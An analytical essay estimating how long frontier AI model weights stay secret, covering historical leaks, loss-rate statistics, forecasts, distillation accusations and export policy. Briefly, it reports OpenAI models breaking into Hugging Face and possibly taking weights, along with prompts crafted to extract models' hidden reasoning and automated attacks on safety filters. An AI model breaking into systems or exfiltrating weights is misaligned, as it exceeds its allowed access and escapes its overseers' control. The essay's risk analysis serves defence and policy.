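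Defenders have the same tools and some advantages. They can read their own source code, they get each new model before the public does, and they can attack their own systems thousands of times without having to avoid detection. Google DeepMind's AI agents have proved security guarantees for the code behind the messaging service Signal, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code*. Unlike an ordinary test, which covers only the inputs that someone tries, a mathematical proof can cover every input, though only for the properties that someone thought to specify. The technique should suit the small program that stands between users and the weights. Microsoft's engineers could check the Xbox One's start-up code by hand because it was short, and AI may make equally thorough checks possible for much larger programs.

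Anthropic has evidence that AI can speed up testing too. It compared an automated attack system with human participants in its bug bounties, using eight questions and three generations of the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months. Attacking a filter is different from breaking into a network, so this is only indirect evidence about weight theft.

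OpenAI argues that defenders have a "meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". That may be true of finding flaws, but fixing them still takes people and time, and proving that a program is secure won't stop an engineer from taking a bribe or misconfiguring a server. In April 2026 a model beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten its hardest network. Anthropic also began its company-wide hardening in April 2026, and expects to finish most of the planned work by July 2027.

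## What estimate can be drawn from these cases?

These cases range from a locked game that crackers had running an hour after its release to Google's search code, which has had no known public leak in 28 years. Averaging them would mean very little. A better estimate would rely more on secrets that resemble a frontier model's weights, a file of about 2 terabytes that stays on guarded servers and that foreign states would like to have.

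### Which past secrets resemble weights on a server?

The figures for access and size in this table are rough.

| Secret | Do customers hold a copy? | People with access | Size | Who wants it most | How long one version matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks on films and games | Yes | Up to millions | Bytes (a key) to gigabytes (a game) | Pirates and hobbyists | Months to years |
| Private source code | Usually not | Tens to thousands | Megabytes to gigabytes | Rivals, fans, extortionists, states | Years |
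| State hacking tools | No, but a target can capture one | Probably hundreds | Kilobytes (one tool) to terabytes (a collection) | Other states and criminals | Years |
| Unreleased films | No | Probably hundreds | Gigabytes | Pirates | Months |
| AI weights sent to partners | Yes | Dozens to thousands | Tens to hundreds of gigabytes | Hobbyists | Months |
| Frontier weights on servers | No | Perhaps 1,000 can use them, fewer can copy them | About 2 terabytes | States, rivals and criminals | Months |

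How long weights stay secret depends most on whether customers hold a copy. Copy protection on films and games and the leaks of LLaMA and miqu are therefore weak evidence here, but they would become relevant again if a frontier developer started shipping its weights to customers.

Of these cases, state hacking tools faced adversaries most like those of frontier AI model weights. The NSA and the CIA had professional security and kept the tools from the public, and other governments badly wanted them. Although targets could capture the tools in use, their history is the best available guide to silent theft.

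Unreleased films are a better guide to public leaks because films, like models, lose much of their value within months. But people who leak films want an audience, whereas most of those who could use frontier weights would rather keep them to themselves. The risk of a public leak is therefore probably lower for weights than for films, and the film cases have no bearing on theft by spies.

AI companies have two advantages over most owners of past secrets. Their model files are large, and they replace them often. Windows source code stolen in 2000 was still partly in use years later, but a thief who wants to keep up with frontier models has to steal each successor too, and each attempt gives the company another chance to notice.

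### From cases to yearly rates

The twelve locks in the earlier table held for a total of 405 months, or about 34 years, so their yearly loss rate is 0.36. Half had failed within 11 months, whereas at a constant rate half would have lasted at least 23 months. Two of the twelve, HDCP and the Xbox One, account for two-thirds of the total time. A single rate is a poor description of a group this varied, and AI companies may vary just as much.

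The count for films is better, because Byers and colleagues checked 312 popular films and found seven that had leaked before they opened. If we guess that each film existed in a watchable form for six months before opening, that is seven leaks in 156 film-years, or about 0.045 per film per year. With three months, the rate would be about 0.09.

A large collection of the NSA's hacking tools leaked to the public in 2016, and one of the CIA's in 2017. Counting both agencies from 2000 to 2026 gives two leaks in 52 agency-years, or about 0.04 per agency per year. This rate is close to the figure for films, but that is partly a coincidence, since both figures depend on an arbitrary choice of period. No comparable rate exists for source code, because nobody has counted the companies that never lost any.

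### Eighteen company-years

Frontier AI's own record is short. OpenAI has kept its leading models closed since GPT-3 in May 2020, Google since PaLM in April 2022, Anthropic since the first Claude in March 2023 and xAI since Grok in November 2023. By early December 2026, these periods had reached 6.5, 4.7, 3.7 and 3.1 years, a total of 18 company-years. xAI has since published some older weights itself, which does not count as a loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025, and none of the four companies appears to have confirmed one since.

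The yearly rate of loss could be above zero even though there were no losses in 18 years, but a high rate would make that record unlikely, so the record can rule out high rates. If the rate is a constant λ, the half-life is 0.693/λ and the chance of no losses in *T* company-years is exp(−λT). The usual cut-off is the rate at which that chance is only 5 per cent. Solving exp(−λT) = 0.05 gives a highest plausible rate of about 3/T, which statisticians call a 95 per cent upper bound.

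With 18 company-years, the upper bound on the loss rate is 3/18, or 0.17 a year, so the half-life for one company is at least four years. But if five companies are each keeping a frontier model secret, their rates add up to a bound of 0.83 a year, and the half-life until the first loss could be as short as ten months. The ten-month figure matters more for a policy that fails as soon as any one frontier model gets out.

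These figures are worst cases. At a rate of 0.04 losses per company per year, there would have been about an even chance of seeing no losses in 18 years. The half-life would be 18 years for one company and three and a half years for the first loss among five. The true rate could easily be lower. The record is consistent with anything from a negligible risk to a loss somewhere in the industry every year or so.

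The estimate also depends on when the count starts. Few people outside the field wanted GPT-3's weights in 2020, so they were easier to keep secret in those early years. Starting no earlier than March 2023 leaves 14 company-years, raises the bound to 0.21 and cuts the shortest half-life for one company to just over three years.

Counting a past leak changes the result more. With one loss, the bound is 4.74/T, the rate at which there would have been a 5 per cent chance of one loss or none. With two losses, it is 6.3/T.

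| Losses counted in 18 company-years | Average rate per year | Highest plausible rate | Shortest half-life, one company | Shortest half-life, first loss among five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.17 | 4.2 years | 10 months |
| One | 0.06 | 0.26 | 2.6 years | 6 months |
| Two | 0.11 | 0.35 | 2 years | 5 months |

Mistral's "miqu" is one candidate, but it leaked from a customer that had a copy. Counting it would also require adding the roughly 3.2 years that Mistral has kept such models, which lowers the bound from 0.26 to 0.22. The incomplete models that intruders reached at Fireworks AI are a weaker candidate, since nothing suggests that they came from a frontier developer. Notion, one of the affected customers, used Fireworks to run open-weight models, according to Greig, and those were never secret.

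### Thefts that nobody reports

The count covers only losses that became public. If the public learns of a fraction *d* of all thefts, the true rate is the observed rate divided by *d*. A public leak of a frontier model would be obvious within days, so *d* is close to 1 and the bound of 0.17 a year holds. For silent theft, the bound could be far too low. If the public learns of half of all thefts, the bound becomes 0.33 a year. If it learns of a tenth, the absence of known losses rules out almost nothing, because the bound rises to 1.7 a year, with a half-life of five months.

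There is little evidence about *d*. Dean reports a security workshop poll in which ten participants gave the US government a 46.9 per cent chance of discovering within a month a state's theft of frontier weights in 2027. The government might not announce what it found. If it announced half of these discoveries within the month, the public would hear of roughly a quarter of thefts in that time, and the bound would be about 0.7 a year. Other thefts might become public later.

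Delay matters even if every theft comes out eventually. The theft of Symantec's code and the Chinese copying of an NSA exploit each took about six years to become public. If six years is the average delay and thefts were equally likely at any point in the 18 company-years, only about 31 per cent of them would have surfaced by now, because most of those company-years are recent. The 18 company-years would then count as fewer than six, and the bound would rise to 0.54 a year. The six-year average may be too pessimistic, because both cases are well known partly for their long delays.

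### What forecasters expect

Forecasts can account for factors missing from the record of past leaks, such as how hard states are trying to steal model weights. Converting a probability *p* over *t* years to a constant yearly rate of −ln(1 − *p*)/*t* makes forecasts with different deadlines comparable.

Several forecasts come from Metaculus, which collects people's probability estimates, and Manifold, where people bet play money. Metaculus' *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022) covers a leak or hack, apparently of OPT-175B, which Meta had just begun offering to approved researchers. On Manifold, *Will a major AI lab announce that the weights of one of…* covers a cyberattack on Meta, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, and *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights…* covers only Russia. The other forecasts in the table are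 Dean's scenario, published with *AI 2027*, and a poll, cited by Dean, of people at an AI security workshop in Berkeley.

| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | Answer | Yearly rate implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: public leak or hack of the 175B model by 2023 | May 2022 to January 2023 | 57 | 1% | 0.015 for that model, if it applied to the whole period |
| Workshop poll: a state will "most likely" steal weights from a US company before 2030 | November 2024 | 27 | 78% agree | At least 0.14 for all US companies, for those who agree |
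| Dean: China steals the leading US model in early 2027 | April 2025 | One author | A scenario | About 0.4 for the leading company, if the date is a median |
| Manifold: theft publicly attributed to a Russian actor before 2030 | December 2025 | 3 | 50% | 0.17 for all frontier developers |
| Manifold: one of four companies discloses a theft before 2027 | May 2026 | 36 | 41% | 0.8 for the four, or 0.2 each |

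The 78 per cent is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the probability of a theft. Someone could agree while thinking a theft only slightly more likely than not over five years, and that belief implies a rate of just 0.14 thefts a year for the whole industry, or under 0.03 for each of five companies. The respondents had also chosen to attend a workshop on AI security, so they were probably more worried than most security professionals.

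Dean's scenario implies a much higher rate. It describes one plausible course of events, and its date for the theft need not be Dean's median estimate. But part of the forecast has held up well. In April 2025 Dean expected the leading American company to be at about security level 3 in December 2026, and the Financial Times reported this month that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below it. The scenario puts the theft in 2027, so that prediction remains untested.

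The 41 per cent on Manifold is from 9 May 2026 and is now out of date. None of the four companies is known to have disclosed such a theft since then, and less than four weeks of the year remain. At the rate implied in May, the chance would now be about 6 per cent. There was reason to doubt that rate even then. The bets came to only 1,800 units of play money, and one automated trader put the chance at 18 per cent, which implies about 0.08 a year for each company. Another argued that a theft has to succeed, include the weights and be announced, which companies have every incentive to avoid. The question also counts any attack since the market opened about two and a half years earlier, so some of the 41 per cent may be for thefts that had already happened by May. The 50 per cent for Russia comes from only three traders and has almost no value as a forecast.

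The Metaculus question *Will the model weights of any AI system developed by a frontier…* covers any theft or leak before 2030. It had six forecasters in December 2024. The page showed 65 per cent and 57 per cent, but labelled both as entries in a prediction form, so they may not be the crowd's forecast. If the crowd's forecast was 65 per cent, it would imply a rate of about 0.2 a year for all frontier developers together.

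Forecasters have also considered whether an AI could steal its own weights. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. By 9 September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7 per cent chance of confirmation before 2027 that those models had taken any OpenAI weights (*Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm" in the July…*). This figure covers a single past incident, so it can't be converted into a yearly rate.

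Individual events seem to sway forecasters strongly. The 57 people who gave 1 per cent for the 175B model were right that it would not leak in 2022. Two months after their question closed, LLaMA leaked within a week of a similar limited release by the same company. Google DeepMind later restricted the weights of its protein model AlphaFold 3 to approved applicants. Traders on Manifold's *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?*, which cited LLaMA in its description, put the chance of a leak at 75 per cent. Only four people traded, but the jump from 1 to 75 per cent for such similar releases is a reason not to rely heavily on either number.

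### Separate ranges for leaks and silent theft

A reasonable range for the rate at which a company's best model leaks publicly is 0.01 to 0.1 a year, with 0.04 as a middle value. The middle value has some support in the data, since films, the two agencies and the 18 company-years all fit a rate near 0.04. The ends of the range are judgements. The lower end allows for the size of the file and the lack of thieves who would want to publish it. The upper end allows for the possibility that recent attacks on AI companies and their suppliers are a sign of worse to come.

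For silent theft by a leading state, the estimated rate is 0.05 to 0.5 a year, a range based almost entirely on judgement. The low end matches the earlier calculation for five spies who each have a 1 per cent chance per year of getting a complete copy out. The high end is based on how well the companies could stop an attack. Dean defines a security level as a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attacker of the corresponding level who tries to steal the weights in under two months. A company that just meets the standard and faces six such attempts in a year has a 26 per cent chance of losing its weights, equivalent to a rate of about 0.3. OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly a level below the standard for ordinary operations by leading states, so each attempt against them would have more than a 5 per cent chance of success. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, also says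 that the frontier companies are not protected against a state that makes them a priority target.

A rate above 0.5 thefts per company per year is possible but starts to be hard to reconcile with the absence of publicly known thefts. At 0.5, the four companies would have suffered about nine thefts in 18 company-years. If thefts become public after six years on average, nearly three should be known by now, and the chance that none would be is only 6 per cent. But if states can hide nine out of ten thefts permanently, it would not be surprising that none has become public.

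| | Public leak | Silent theft by a leading state |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly rate for one company | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| Half-life, one company | 7 to 70 years | 17 months to 14 years |
| Half-life, first loss among five | 17 months to 14 years | 3 months to 3 years |
| Chance of losing a given model within six months | 0.5 to 5% | 2.5 to 22% |

The figures for five companies assume that losses are independent. They probably aren't, because the companies share some suppliers and cloud providers, and a state that finds a way into one may try it on the others. If the rate per company stays the same, these links make the first loss come later on average but make several losses at once more likely. A state might also stop trying to steal models once it had one good one.

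### Does the choice of cases bias the answer?

The known cases leave out secrets that were kept and thefts that nobody detected. The first omission mainly distorts the estimate for public leaks and the second mainly distorts the estimate for theft by spies, so the two do not cancel out.

The rate for state hacking tools is the most vulnerable to bias from leaving out secrets that never leaked. The NSA and the CIA are in the count because they had famous leaks. If four similar agencies in other countries kept their tools out of public view over the same period, the count becomes two losses in 156 combined years, and the rate falls to 0.013 a year. The film rate doesn't have this problem because the researchers picked the films by box office, though the website they used missed some leaks.

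The 18 company-years have the opposite bias. They exclude Meta and Mistral, which both lost weights, because the companies or their customers had handed out files. That exclusion is sound for a company that keeps its weights on servers, but it removes every known loss by a large developer. Including both companies from 2023 onwards gives two losses in 25 company-years, or 0.08 a year. This is probably too low for them, because Meta published many of its models and had fewer secrets to lose. Still, both 0.013 and 0.08 fall within the range for a public leak.

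No such check is available for undetected thefts. A better list of old cases would not help much, because it would still omit them. The estimate would improve if companies let outsiders search their systems for traces of past intrusions and publish both the number of companies searched and the number of thefts found.

### If AI is changing the rate

A constant rate may be the wrong model. Swire thought that secrets were already becoming shorter-lived in 2015, and AI has since made break-ins much cheaper. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argued that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already given reason to expect that frontier models could carry out such an attack. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, similarly describes the latest models'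 abilities as in line with long-term trends. It notes that researchers in early 2025 predicted the next year's scores on a difficult programming test fairly accurately. Steady progress gives defenders time to prepare, but it also means that a rate averaged over the years since 2020 may be too low for today.

If the rate has been rising, older company-years are weaker evidence about today's risk. If it doubles every year, for example, a clean year that ended two years ago provides only a quarter as much evidence as one ending now. The table converts the 18 company-years into their equivalent at today's rate. Its middle column gives the current rate at which a clean record would have had a 50% chance, and the last column gives the half-life from now if that rate keeps growing at the same pace.

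| How fast the rate grows | Equivalent company-years | Even-chance rate today | Highest plausible rate today | Half-life from now, one company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 18 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 18 years |
| Doubles every three years | 11 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 5.5 years |
| Doubles every year | 5.4 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 2.2 years |

Cybercrime figures give some support to doubling every three years. Losses reported to the FBI roughly doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. A panel of AI experts surveyed by the institute in May and June 2026 gave median forecasts for 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. Even in the rapid case, losses would double only about every three and a half years. Many of the experts also expected most of the growth to come from deception,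 such as deepfakes and personalised messages. Deception can fool an employee, but that is only one part of stealing 2 terabytes from a guarded data centre.

Attack capabilities are improving much faster than cybercrime losses are growing. The UK institute's tests went from a weakly defended network to its hardest one in eight months. If the danger to weights doubles every year, the range for a public leak should rise, perhaps to between 0.05 and 0.2. But that would happen only if defences did not improve, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both moved large numbers of engineers to security this year. Defences could even improve faster than attacks. If a rate of 0.04 halved every year, the expected number of losses over all future years would total less than 0.06, and a company would have a 94 per cent chance of never losing its weights.

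These assumptions matter much more over several years than over a few months. If we start from the even-chance rates in the table, a company has a 2 per cent chance of a public leak in the next six months if the rate stays constant, and a 7 per cent chance if it doubles every year. Over three years, the chances are 11 per cent and 73 per cent.

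## How soon do rivals catch up without stealing the weights?

The sooner rivals can build an equally good model, the less a stolen copy of the weights is worth. If they can do it in six months, the weights do not have to stay secret for three years. Rivals can catch up without the weights through their own research, by training on the model's answers, or by learning the developer's methods.

### How far behind are the free models?

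Free models limit the value of stolen weights, since few people would risk stealing a model when they could download one as good. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. On that index, it found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points. In April, for example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open model Kimi K2.6, which scored 152. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.

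Other estimates are mostly longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in hacking and about seven in answering questions about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found a gap in hacking of four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, put the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives a shorter lag, calculating that the open model GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model 3.4 months older. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks, separating those with public questions from those with private ones.

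| Estimate | What the tests covered | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
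| CAISI, April 2026 | Several fields | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The difference between results on public and private benchmarks suggests that the shorter estimates understate the lag. Public questions can end up in a model's training data, and open models may benefit from this more than closed ones. Tech Jacks Solutions points out that Epoch's comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the real lag may be more than four months.

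The lag also varies a lot by skill. Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, came out on 16 July 2026 and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at programming the visible parts of websites, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But it was still well behind the leading American models in hacking, The Decoder reports.

Leading American developers have less to gain from each other's weights. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156, and the two models came out a week apart.

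Matching an older model also gets cheaper. AISI compared prices on hacking tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released five months later and about as capable on these tests, cost 28 cents, about one forty-fifth as much. The gap was smaller between GLM-5.2, at $6.12, and Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17. These figures use advertised prices, which may not match what it costs to run the models.

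Training costs fall too. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that pace, a training run that needs $100 million of computing today would need about $35 million in a year and $12.5 million in two, even if chips got no cheaper. Epoch found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched the frontier within a year. So a year after someone steals a model that needs ten data-centre chips to run, other people may be running something similar at home.

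### Training on a model's answers

Distillation lets a company skip some of the work of catching up by training its own model, the student, on answers from another model, the teacher. Engineers write many questions that require the abilities they want, such as fixing faulty code. They send the questions to the teacher, discard the poor answers and fine-tune the student on the rest. At each point in an answer, the student assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts its weights to make the teacher's word more likely. After enough examples, the student answers new questions of the same kind much as the teacher would.

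The student model has different weights from the teacher, and it can be far smaller and use a different architecture, so engineers don't need to see the teacher's weights or architecture to train it. A former official told Fortune (2026) that American export rules do not count querying a model as exporting it.

Distillation also moves much less data than a theft of the weights. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, Fox News reported. If each answer was 1,000 tokens, or about 4 kilobytes, the answers would total 64 gigabytes, about 3 per cent of the size of a 2-terabyte model. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, they would cost $320,000. A limit on outgoing data can't block these answers without also blocking ordinary customers. The accounts averaged fewer than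 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach.

### The September advisory

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The table lists the main accusations, as reported in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

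| Company | American models | What the company allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Training data for R1 and V3, including reasoning and legal work |
| Moonshot AI | Claude, GPT and Gemini | Programming and mathematics for Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Customer service and multi-step tasks for Qwen |
| MiniMax | Claude and Gemini | Training data for M2 |
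| StepFun | Claude and GPT-5 | Programming and multi-step tasks for Step 4 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | Step-by-step reasoning |

The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the companies allegedly used false accounts and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed information about the sender. Some requests were meant to make a model write out reasoning that its developer keeps hidden, because a model being trained learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. Lawfare reports that resellers also sell logs of their customers' questions and answers to Chinese model makers, so a company can train on another model's answers without querying that model.

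Much of the published evidence concerns the queries. The agencies describe groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and up to millions of questions on a single topic. These patterns are good evidence that someone was collecting answers in bulk, but they don't show how much the answers improved the Chinese models. The agencies nevertheless call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

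The release dates make that claim harder to accept for some models. DeepSeek released the first R1 in January 2025, before several of the models it allegedly distilled, including Claude 3.7 and Grok 4, had come out, so those models could only have helped with later versions. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, less than seven weeks before Kimi K3. That was probably long enough for its answers to improve the last stages of K3's training, but not to be the basis of the whole model. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers had said in July, before the advisory, that evidence for the claims about K3 was lacking, and that some had pointed to its technical innovations. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot on 30 September.

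The agencies also called DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it left out the cost of distilled data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that DeepSeek had already said the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. The agencies said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", and SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state had directed them.

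None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web. China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, said that American companies also distill models, and threatened countermeasures, according to AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*. The government did not answer the accusations against individual companies, according to The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

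American companies also disagree about distillation. Caixin Global (2026) reports that in July, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face signed a joint letter defending it as an essential technique. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin that neither country's law defines it clearly enough to sue over. The agencies suggest that developers could give suspected distillers slightly worse answers without telling them. But a developer that mistook an ordinary heavy user for a distiller would be secretly selling that customer a worse product.

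### What distillation fails to copy

A student model learns only from the teacher's collected answers, so it can miss skills that the questions did not cover and anything the teacher refused to explain. The Decoder sees Kimi K3's weak hacking results as support for the distillation claims, and they fit this pattern. But Moonshot may have worked less on hacking, and CAISI estimated K3's ability from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

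Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, though a thief with the weights could remove those anyway. A company distilling a model also needs a capable model of its own to start from, and the chips and engineers to train it.

A company that only distills American models may never get ahead of them. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said of Chinese companies that distill these models, "they can never get ahead of us", according to AP. But Moonshot also does its own research, and its K3 model beat the American models on at least one kind of programming.

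Distillation works only on a model that outsiders can query. A developer can prevent it by not releasing the model, but a thief could still steal the weights.

### Methods that fit in a person's head

A rival that learns how a developer trains its models can use the same methods before the developer's next model goes on sale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that four properties affect how easily an algorithmic insight gets out: its size, how many people need it, where it is kept and whether outsiders can work it out from the product.

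Weights are easier to protect than technical insights. They are huge, few people need to copy them, they can stay on central servers, and customers can't reconstruct a frontier model's weights from its answers. An insight may take only a few lines to describe, dozens of engineers may need it every day, and an employee can take it to a rival without copying any files.

Rivals can sometimes learn the insight from the product itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. OpenAI previewed its first, o1, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a rival, R1, four months later.

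Their July 2026 report drew on 20 experts and lists 44 attack vectors, in the same nine categories as RAND's earlier report on weights. Six are specific to insights, including looking over someone's shoulder and getting information from former employees. A glimpse of a screen could be enough to steal an insight, but it would be at most a small step towards stealing 2 terabytes of weights. The experts thought even amateurs with $1,000 could exploit former employees, exposed passwords or badly configured systems. They worried most about human sources, including staff who reveal too much in conference talks.

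The report's five security levels correspond to the same five grades of attacker as RAND's levels for weights. Level 1 adds little to ordinary precautions. At level 2, staff share sensitive research only with the teams that need it. At level 3, the company divides the research into formal compartments, labels documents and monitors staff for unusual behaviour. At level 4, it separates the compartments with encryption, shields rooms against eavesdropping and restricts travel. At level 5, people work on the most sensitive insights only in isolated buildings, which may include living quarters.

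A company can secure its weights and still let researchers talk freely, but protecting insights means restricting those conversations. This slows research, because new methods often come from combining several people's ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore suggest that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to target the weights.

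### Does theft or competition come first?

Frontier companies have no known losses, which makes 0.17 a year the highest plausible loss rate. At that rate, the chance of losing a model in its first six months is 1 − e^(−0.17 × 0.5), or about 8 per cent. If rivals take six months to match the model, there is about a 92 per cent chance that they will do so before a theft. The table repeats the calculation for other lags and rates, including 0.5 a year, the top of the range for silent theft.

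| Time until rivals catch up | Chance of earlier loss at 0.04 a year | At 0.17 a year | At 0.5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1% | 6% | 15% |
| 6 months | 2% | 8% | 22% |
| 10 months | 3% | 13% | 34% |

If rivals are six months behind, they are more likely than not to catch up before the weights are stolen, unless the theft rate is above about 1.4 a year, which is nearly three times the top of the range.

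A late theft is also worth less than an early one. Someone who steals the model in month one can use it for five months before rivals catch up, compared with one month for a theft in month five. At a rate of 0.17, the thief's average head start is about a week per model, counting models that nobody steals as zero. If rivals need a year to catch up, the average rises to about a month, because doubling the lag roughly doubles both the chance of a theft and the time the thief can benefit from it. Stopping distillation could therefore make weights more attractive to thieves, because rivals would take longer to catch up.

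These figures are somewhat too low, because the published lags are counted from a model's release, but its weights exist before then. If a company tests a model for three months and rivals match it six months after its release, the weights are worth stealing for nine months. The chance of losing them in that time is 12 per cent.

### When a few months matter

A short lead can be very valuable if defenders need that time to prepare. AISI describes the lag in hacking ability as a window in which defenders can use the best closed models before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Someone who stole Claude Mythos Preview in its first week, for example, could have attacked flaws that the companies testing it had not yet found. The window may already be too short for some users. In October, Epoch reported that the open model GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox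 into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack.

The same lag in months also means a bigger gap in ability when progress is fast. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that better methods triple the effective computing power behind frontier models each year, while larger training runs multiply it by five. Together they multiply it by fifteen a year, or by nearly four in six months, so a rival six months behind has about a quarter of the leader's effective computing power.

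The strongest reason to protect a short lead is that an unreleased model could speed up AI research. Suppose such a model triples the pace of research, and a rival steals it six months before it could have built its own. In those six months the rival could do eighteen months' work, a gain of a year. It would keep that gain long after everyone else had a similar model and the stolen file had lost its value. If the rival had too few chips to run both the model and the experiments, though, it would gain less than a year.

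## What does this mean for policies that rely on secrecy?

A company may earn most of what a model is worth within six months, but a government that wants to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists may need the weights to stay secret for years. This kind of policy is usually called nonproliferation, a term from efforts to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. It can fail as soon as one copy of the weights leaks.

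### From a proposal to export law

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue for nonproliferation in a 2025 strategy paper. They warn that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon. Some people would certainly try, society can't yet reliably stop them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. They therefore propose tracking advanced chips, locking down the weights of models that people could misuse, and building in safeguards against dangerous requests. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, treats their paper as an unusually clear version of a common argument in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts the premises but rejects the conclusion that access has to stay restricted indefinitely.

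Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang separately propose deterrence between rival great powers. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would have to expect them to sabotage its projects.

The US government nearly turned the part about weights into law. In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which would have required companies to get a licence before sending the closed weights of the most advanced models abroad. The rule covered models that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, and officials would have refused applications by default. It exempted organisations based in the United States and 18 other places, including Japan and Germany, if they met security conditions. The bureau said it was this strict because "even one case of diversion" posed an extreme risk. A terrorist group that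 got the weights might have the model's abilities permanently, and nobody could easily stop further copying. The rule did not restrict open weights or the use of a model over the internet.

The licence requirement for weights never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave as its main reasons the burden on American companies and the offence to dozens of countries that the rule put in a second tier. The bureau did not delete the export category for weights until November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

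By then the government had moved on to controlling who could use a model. President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on 2 June 2026. Developers could choose to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before other trusted partners, according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Whether the order covered a model would depend on classified tests of its hacking ability, as McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains. The order explicitly created no compulsory licence, according to Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

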